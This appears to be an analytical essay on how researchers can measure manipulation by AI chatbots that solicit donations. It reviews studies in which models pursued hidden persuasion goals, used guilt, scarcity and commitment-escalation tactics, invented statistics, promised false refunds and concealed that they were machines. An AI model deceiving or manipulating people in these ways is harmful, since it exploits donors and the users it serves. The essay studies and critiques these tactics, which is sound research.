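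Akbulut and colleagues, who ran the DeepMind evaluation, draw on three accounts of manipulation. For Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), manipulation gets around a person's capacity to reason, usually by hidden means. For Noggle, it puts the person into a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. Barnhill (2014) adds that the influence must make people fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically against their self-interest.

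Suppose Nina, who is comfortably off, has a £1 bonus. A chatbot tells her that 50p would mean little to her but a lot to a hungry child. She feels guilty, gives 50p to a charity that uses it well, and is glad afterwards.

The appeal may have bypassed Nina's reasoning if she gave only to make the guilt go away, but not if the guilt drew her attention to a reason she already accepted. The same words could have either effect, and the 50p she gave doesn't show which they had.

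The bypassing account also has trouble with manipulation that works through reasoning. Suppose Nina mentions her children, and the chatbot claims to be a parent too. She infers that it understands what a hungry child needs, and trusts it more. Her inference is reasonable, but it starts from a lie. Akbulut and colleagues avoid the problem by counting misrepresentation as a way of circumventing reasoning, though "bypassing" then covers much more than the word suggests.

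On Noggle's account, the lie is clearly manipulative because it leaves Nina with a false belief. Her guilt is harder to classify. People who think the well-off have a duty to give would say her guilt fits the situation, while people who think charity is admirable but optional would say nobody should feel guilty about keeping 50p. So two researchers could agree on all the facts of the conversation and still disagree about whether it was manipulative.

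On Barnhill's account, a chatbot may have manipulated a donor even if the donation turned out well, because the test is how that kind of influence typically turns out. The answer therefore depends on what counts as the same kind of influence. Guilt appeals may rarely do the giver much harm when they come from honest charities, but they often do in the wider class of appeals from anyone who wants money.

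The table applies the accounts to three versions of the appeal. Nina gives 50p to the same good charity each time.

| Version of the appeal | Bypassed reasoning | Faulty mental state | Typically against self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| True facts and mild guilt | Not manipulation if she weighs the facts | Not manipulation if the guilt fits | Not manipulation if the guilt fits |
| True facts, repeated until she feels like a criminal | Manipulation | Manipulation | Depends on how such appeals usually turn out |
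| An invented story about a child | Manipulation, if false information counts as bypassing | Manipulation | Depends on how such stories usually turn out |

The accounts differ most on the invented story. Noggle's account treats it as manipulation even if the gift is good for Nina, while Barnhill's might not if stories like it usually lead people to gifts that serve their own interests. Noggle's account is the most useful of the three for judging a donation chatbot, because researchers can check for a false belief without having to settle whether giving harms the giver.

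Even if the story was manipulative, telling it may not have been wrong overall. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as harmful *pro tanto*, meaning it always counts against an act but other considerations may outweigh it. Someone could therefore believe that the chatbot manipulated Nina and that feeding the child justified doing so.

### The Google DeepMind evaluation

The evaluation consisted of nine experiments with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In the policy experiments, 3,603 people each rated their support, from 0 to 100, for a proposal from their own country, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public. They then either chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or, in the control condition, turned over six cards that argued for one side.

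Everyone then rated the proposal again, and could say they would sign a petition and give part of their bonus to one of the invented non-profits.

The researchers tested the model with two prompts that each gave it a hidden goal of moving the participant towards or away from the proposal. The *explicit steering* prompt also told it to use particular manipulative cues. The *non-explicit steering* prompt left out the cues and told it not to invent information or deceive the participant.

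Another language model checked every reply for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an outside group, casting doubt on other sources of information, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies with explicit steering and 8.8 per cent of those with non-explicit steering.

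The percentages in the table below come from the published counts. The researchers counted a view as stronger only if it moved at least halfway from its starting point to the end of the scale. The row for stronger views covers people who started out neutral or on the side the model or cards argued for, and the next row covers people who started out against that side.

| Outcome in the policy experiments | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
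|---|---|---|---|
| View became much stronger | 46.8% | 55.1% | 56.2% |
| Switched sides | 31.5% | 45.7% | about 49% |
| Agreed to sign the petition | 33.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% |
| Donated | 12.1% | 14.6% | 14.7% |

Donation was the only one of the four measures on which the conditions didn't differ significantly. But with non-explicit steering, the odds of donating and the odds of signing a petition were both 1.25 times as high as with the cards. The estimate for signing was more precise because far more people signed than donated, so the nonsignificant result doesn't mean that the chatbot had less influence over donations than over petitions.

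The two chatbot groups combined had a donation rate 2.6 percentage points higher than the cards group, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.2 to 4.9. This post hoc calculation suggests that the chatbot slightly raised the share of people who donated. The published analysis counts only whether people gave, so it doesn't show whether they gave larger amounts.

The two prompts produced almost identical donation rates. The experiment could have missed a true difference of 2 or 3 points in either direction, but the health and finance experiments also found no significant difference between explicit and non-explicit steering. In those experiments, people could spend part of a bonus on a supplement trial or invest it in a fund.

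However, neither prompt produced fully honest persuasion, because the model hid its goal under both. If hidden influence is manipulation, as Susser and colleagues hold, the experiment compared two manipulative chatbots, one of which used more cues. A model that stated its aim at the start would have been a better comparison.

On average, participants rated the chatbot about equally helpful with the explicit steering prompt (4.24 out of 5) and the non-explicit one (4.25), though they found the explicitly steered version somewhat less balanced (3.50 against 3.70). Asking donors whether the chatbot was helpful would therefore be a poor way to detect manipulation.

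### What the cues can and can't show

Counting cues is closer to measuring manipulation than counting donations is, but it is still imprecise. The judging model was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples, but its accuracy against human raters was only 57 per cent on a set of harder cases. When experts labelled a small sample of hard cases, their agreement with the model was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rates of 30.3 and 8.8 per cent are therefore uncertain, though their ranking is more reliable because the same model judged both sets of replies.

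A chatbot can also use a cue without manipulating anyone. The researchers count an appeal to fear only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, but they count an appeal to guilt whenever it makes people feel that they are acting badly by doing nothing, whether or not they are. Nina's chatbot could therefore count as manipulative even if everything it told her was true and her guilt was reasonable.

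Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while maligning outsiders and casting doubt on other sources were associated with more change in belief. These correlations don't show that guilt is ineffective, because the model might use it when a person resists, as the human persuaders in the 2019 dialogues may have done. The team also didn't correct for the number of correlations it tested.

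Randomly assigning the prompts avoids the problem of resistance, but it tests all the cues together. If some cues attract donors and others drive them away, their effects on the donation rate could cancel out. Researchers would have to assign the cues separately to find out whether this happens.

### Persuasive efficacy and the matched charity

Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because a conversation may contain both honest arguments and manipulative cues, and a change in belief or behaviour doesn't show which caused it. Even with explicit steering, about 70 per cent of replies contained none of the eight manipulative cues. "Persuasive" is the more accurate word, though some of the paper's headings still use "manipulative efficacy".

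Because the researchers match the charity to the participant's final belief, a donation can also follow a failed attempt at persuasion. Suppose the model argues for facial recognition, and a participant called Omar ends up more opposed to it than before. The researchers then offer him the "Digital Liberties Coalition", which campaigns against the technology, and he gives it £1. The model has failed to persuade Omar and may even have provoked him into giving.

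It is unclear how the researchers would count Omar's gift. They say the non-profit matched the participant's final view, but they also define the outcome as a gift to an organisation aligned with the model's goal. If every gift counts, the donation rate includes people who donated to oppose that goal.

If a study counts only gifts that match the chatbot's goal, the donation rate can rise without anyone becoming more willing to give. Suppose one person in five gives to whichever group they are offered. If the chatbot increases the share of people on its side from 60 to 70 per cent, gifts to that side rise from 12 to 14 per cent of participants. The chatbot would have changed people's minds, but the increase wouldn't show that it was any better at getting them to donate.

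On either reading, the researchers never asked anyone to fund a cause they opposed at the time. The donation task therefore couldn't test whether a chatbot can get people to spend money against their convictions, which would be a much more worrying ability.

### Hidden intent and undisclosed identity

In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to hide their aim, which left people with a false idea of why the chatbot said what it did.

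Hiding a chatbot's fundraising aim is manipulative on both Susser's account and Noggle's, even if every statement is true and the gift does good. How much this matters depends on whether people would have discounted the message if they had known the aim. A chatbot can easily avoid the problem by saying in its first message that it is raising money.

In the fundraising contest, Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell people whether their partner was a human or a machine, or ask which they thought it was. An appeal based on facts about the charity doesn't depend on the speaker being human, because the charity uses the money the same way whoever describes it.

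Other appeals do depend on the donor believing the chatbot is human. A chatbot exploits that belief if it says that it gives every month, or that refusing would hurt its feelings. Even if it says nothing false, it may benefit because people find it awkward to turn down another person. Failing to disclose that it is a machine is manipulative to the extent that the appeal relies on this mistake. A small label may not correct the mistake, as a third of people in the 2020 test still thought "Jessie (bot)" was human.

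### Escalating commitments and anticipated regret

Commitment escalation, another tactic from the petition experiments, leads people step by step to a pledge, so that refusing at the end would feel inconsistent. Every step can rely on true statements. Most people agree that children shouldn't go hungry, and a chatbot can reasonably point out that a gift would fit with that belief.

Asking people easier questions before requesting a donation becomes manipulative when those questions are meant to trap them. Someone who agrees that children matter hasn't agreed that this charity is effective or that they can spare the money. If they give because they feel bound by an answer whose purpose they didn't know, they are giving too much weight to consistency. Telling people at the start what the chatbot will ask for would remove much of this problem, and researchers could measure how much donations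 fell as a result.

Appeals to anticipated regret are easier to assess because they involve a prediction. The chatbot asks people to imagine how they will feel if they don't donate. If they would regret it, the chatbot is helping them think ahead. But if hardly anyone who keeps a 40p bonus thinks about it again, the chatbot is encouraging a false prediction, and the emotion it produces doesn't fit the facts.

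Researchers could check this by asking people in the control condition the next day whether they regretted keeping their money. Their answers would probably depend on the stakes, since people may well regret not helping a dying friend but not regret keeping 40p from a stranger's charity. Among these people, the tactic would be most misleading for the small gifts these experiments use.

### Facts about impact, true and false

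Giving people facts about what a gift achieves is the clearest case of rational persuasion among these tactics, provided the facts are true and fairly chosen. It would still work if the chatbot announced what it was doing. But donors have to take the facts on trust, so a dishonest persuader can easily copy the tactic.

In the experiments on political opinions, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The total number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people's feeling that they had learned a lot.

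The researchers didn't randomly assign people to true or false claims, so these results don't prove that false claims persuade as well as true ones. The results also concern attitudes, not donations. Still, participants were poor at spotting false claims, and if donors are no better, a chatbot could raise as much money with invented figures as with real ones.

Noels and colleagues describe a more deliberate test, in which researchers instructed AI agents to make up plausible statistics for personalised debates. The agents changed people's positions more than standard human arguments did. The result doesn't show how much the lying contributed, because the agents' arguments also differed in being personalised and coming from an AI. To measure that, researchers would need to have the same AI argue with true statistics in one group and false ones in another.

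### A charity request and a con

Asking for a charitable donation is very different from trying to get money by trickery. OpenAI introduced MakeMePay to test the second, with a model that tries to get a payment by any means and has no specific cause to support. If the model succeeds, it is much harder to say that the person was simply helping others.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of request to study whether a short lesson about AI protects people from persuasion. They analysed results from 274 adults in the United States. About half spent around 15 minutes playing a language model in training, predicting words, imitating example answers and choosing the replies that people preferred. The exercise included examples of persuasive and manipulative language. The others watched an 11-minute video about the history of AI.

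Each person then faced one of three tasks, assigned at random. A chatbot built on GPT-4o asked for a donation to Save the Children, played the MakeMePay con artist, or recommended a hotel. People in the charity and MakeMePay tasks could pay up to $100. They knew the money was imaginary but were told to treat it as real.

| Result | Video | Training exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to give to Save the Children | 75.9% (41 of 54) | 69.2% (36 of 52) |
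| Agreed to pay in MakeMePay | 32.4% (11 of 34) | 26.2% (11 of 42) |
| Mean charity gift, among those who gave | $62.54 | $71.81 |
| Mean MakeMePay payment, among those who paid | $60.82 | $43.18 |

Acceptance fell by 6.7 percentage points for the charity and 6.2 points for MakeMePay. Neither fall is statistically significant, and the groups were so small that either result is also consistent with a true fall of more than 20 points or a true rise of 10. The training had a significant effect only when the team combined the results of all three tasks. The largest fall, about 15 points, was in the hotel task.

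Charity donations may have fallen because the training helped people resist an appeal that would have manipulated them, or because it made them reject good reasons to give. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the training seems to have made people more resistant to persuasion in general, without clearly helping them tell legitimate requests from manipulative ones. A safety team that counted every lost donation as a success would miss any cases in which people rejected good reasons to give.

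The amounts faintly suggest that trained people were more discerning. Counting people who paid nothing, the average charity gift was about $50 among trained people and $47 among the others, while the average MakeMePay payment was about $11 among trained people and $20 among the others. But only 11 people in each group paid the con artist, so chance could easily explain the difference. An experiment with several hundred people per group and real money would be a much better test.

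Among people who watched the video, the charity request succeeded more than twice as often as the con. This suggests that a good cause accounts for much of the giving in a charity experiment, and that a model's success at raising donations may be a poor guide to how much money it could get without one. It doesn't show that honest persuasion works better than deception, because the requests also differed in purpose and recipient.

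Fan and colleagues also cite OpenAI's MakeMePay tests, in which models succeeded against other models up to 57 per cent of the time. They suggest that such tests may overestimate how easily people give in, although the conversations also involved different persuaders.

What people and chatbots said revealed more about manipulation than the payments did. One participant paid because the model had promised a refund if things didn't work out. The MakeMePay chatbot used scarcity, such as an offer that will soon disappear, in 230 sentences, while the charity chatbot used it in only two. People rated the MakeMePay chatbot's ethics at 4.89 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.58 for the charity chatbot, which suggests that many people did not find a chatbot designed to cheat them especially unethical.

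### Crossing the message with the recipient

Suppose a charity's chatbot truthfully says that a pound pays for a week of school meals. A fraudster copies the chatbot, including that claim, for an organisation that does nothing. If people know neither organisation and can't look either one up, they have no reason to respond differently. The two chatbots should then raise the same amount on average, even though only the fraudster's donors are cheated.

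An experiment can distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion by varying the honesty of the message separately from the value of the recipient. Researchers would randomly assign people to one of four combinations of chatbot and recipient. The genuine recipient would provide a week of meals for each pound donated, and the worthless one would achieve nothing with the money. The honest chatbot would tell the truth about its recipient, while the deceptive chatbot would claim in either case that a pound pays for a whole term of meals.

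The recipients would need equally unfamiliar names, so neither benefited from an existing reputation. The chatbots would need to ask for money in the same way and produce messages of similar length. Afterwards, the researchers would explain everything and return any money given because of a false claim or to the worthless recipient.

The figures below are invented average gifts from a £1 bonus.

| Message | Genuine recipient | Worthless recipient | Difference |
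|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50p | 10p | 40p |
| Deceptive | 60p | 55p | 5p |
| Difference | 10p | 45p | |

When the recipient is genuine, the deceptive message raises 10p more than the honest one. This is the gain from lying for a cause that people would have reason to support anyway. If a real experiment found that the gain was close to zero, charities would have little financial reason to exaggerate.

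Deception adds 45p for the worthless recipient. That money comes from people who would mostly have kept it if they had known the truth, so it is the table's best measure of how well a chatbot can defraud people. A developer worried about scams would learn more from it than from the total raised for a well-known charity.

When the chatbot's message is honest, people give 40p more to the genuine recipient than to the worthless one, which shows that they respond to what it tells them about the value of the gift. If the difference were tiny, even the honest chatbot would seem to be raising money by charm or pressure rather than by good reasons. An experiment with only a genuine charity can't measure this difference.

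With a deceptive message, the genuine recipient gets only 5p more than the other. If participants could look up the recipients during the experiment, this gap would measure how well they detected the lie. If they couldn't, a gap too large to be chance would suggest that the names or conversations weren't equivalent.

The gap in donations between recipients shrinks from 40p to 5p when the chatbot lies. That 35p change estimates how much deception weakens the link between what a gift achieves and how much people give. Estimating it takes about four times as many people as detecting a 35p difference between two groups, so the experiment would need to be large.

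The design identifies the effects of deception, but some manipulation uses only true statements. To study guilt, for example, researchers could add a chatbot that stated the same facts as the honest one but kept telling reluctant people they were being selfish. If this pressure raised gifts to the worthless recipient as much as gifts to the genuine one, it would be getting money from people whether or not the gift did any good.
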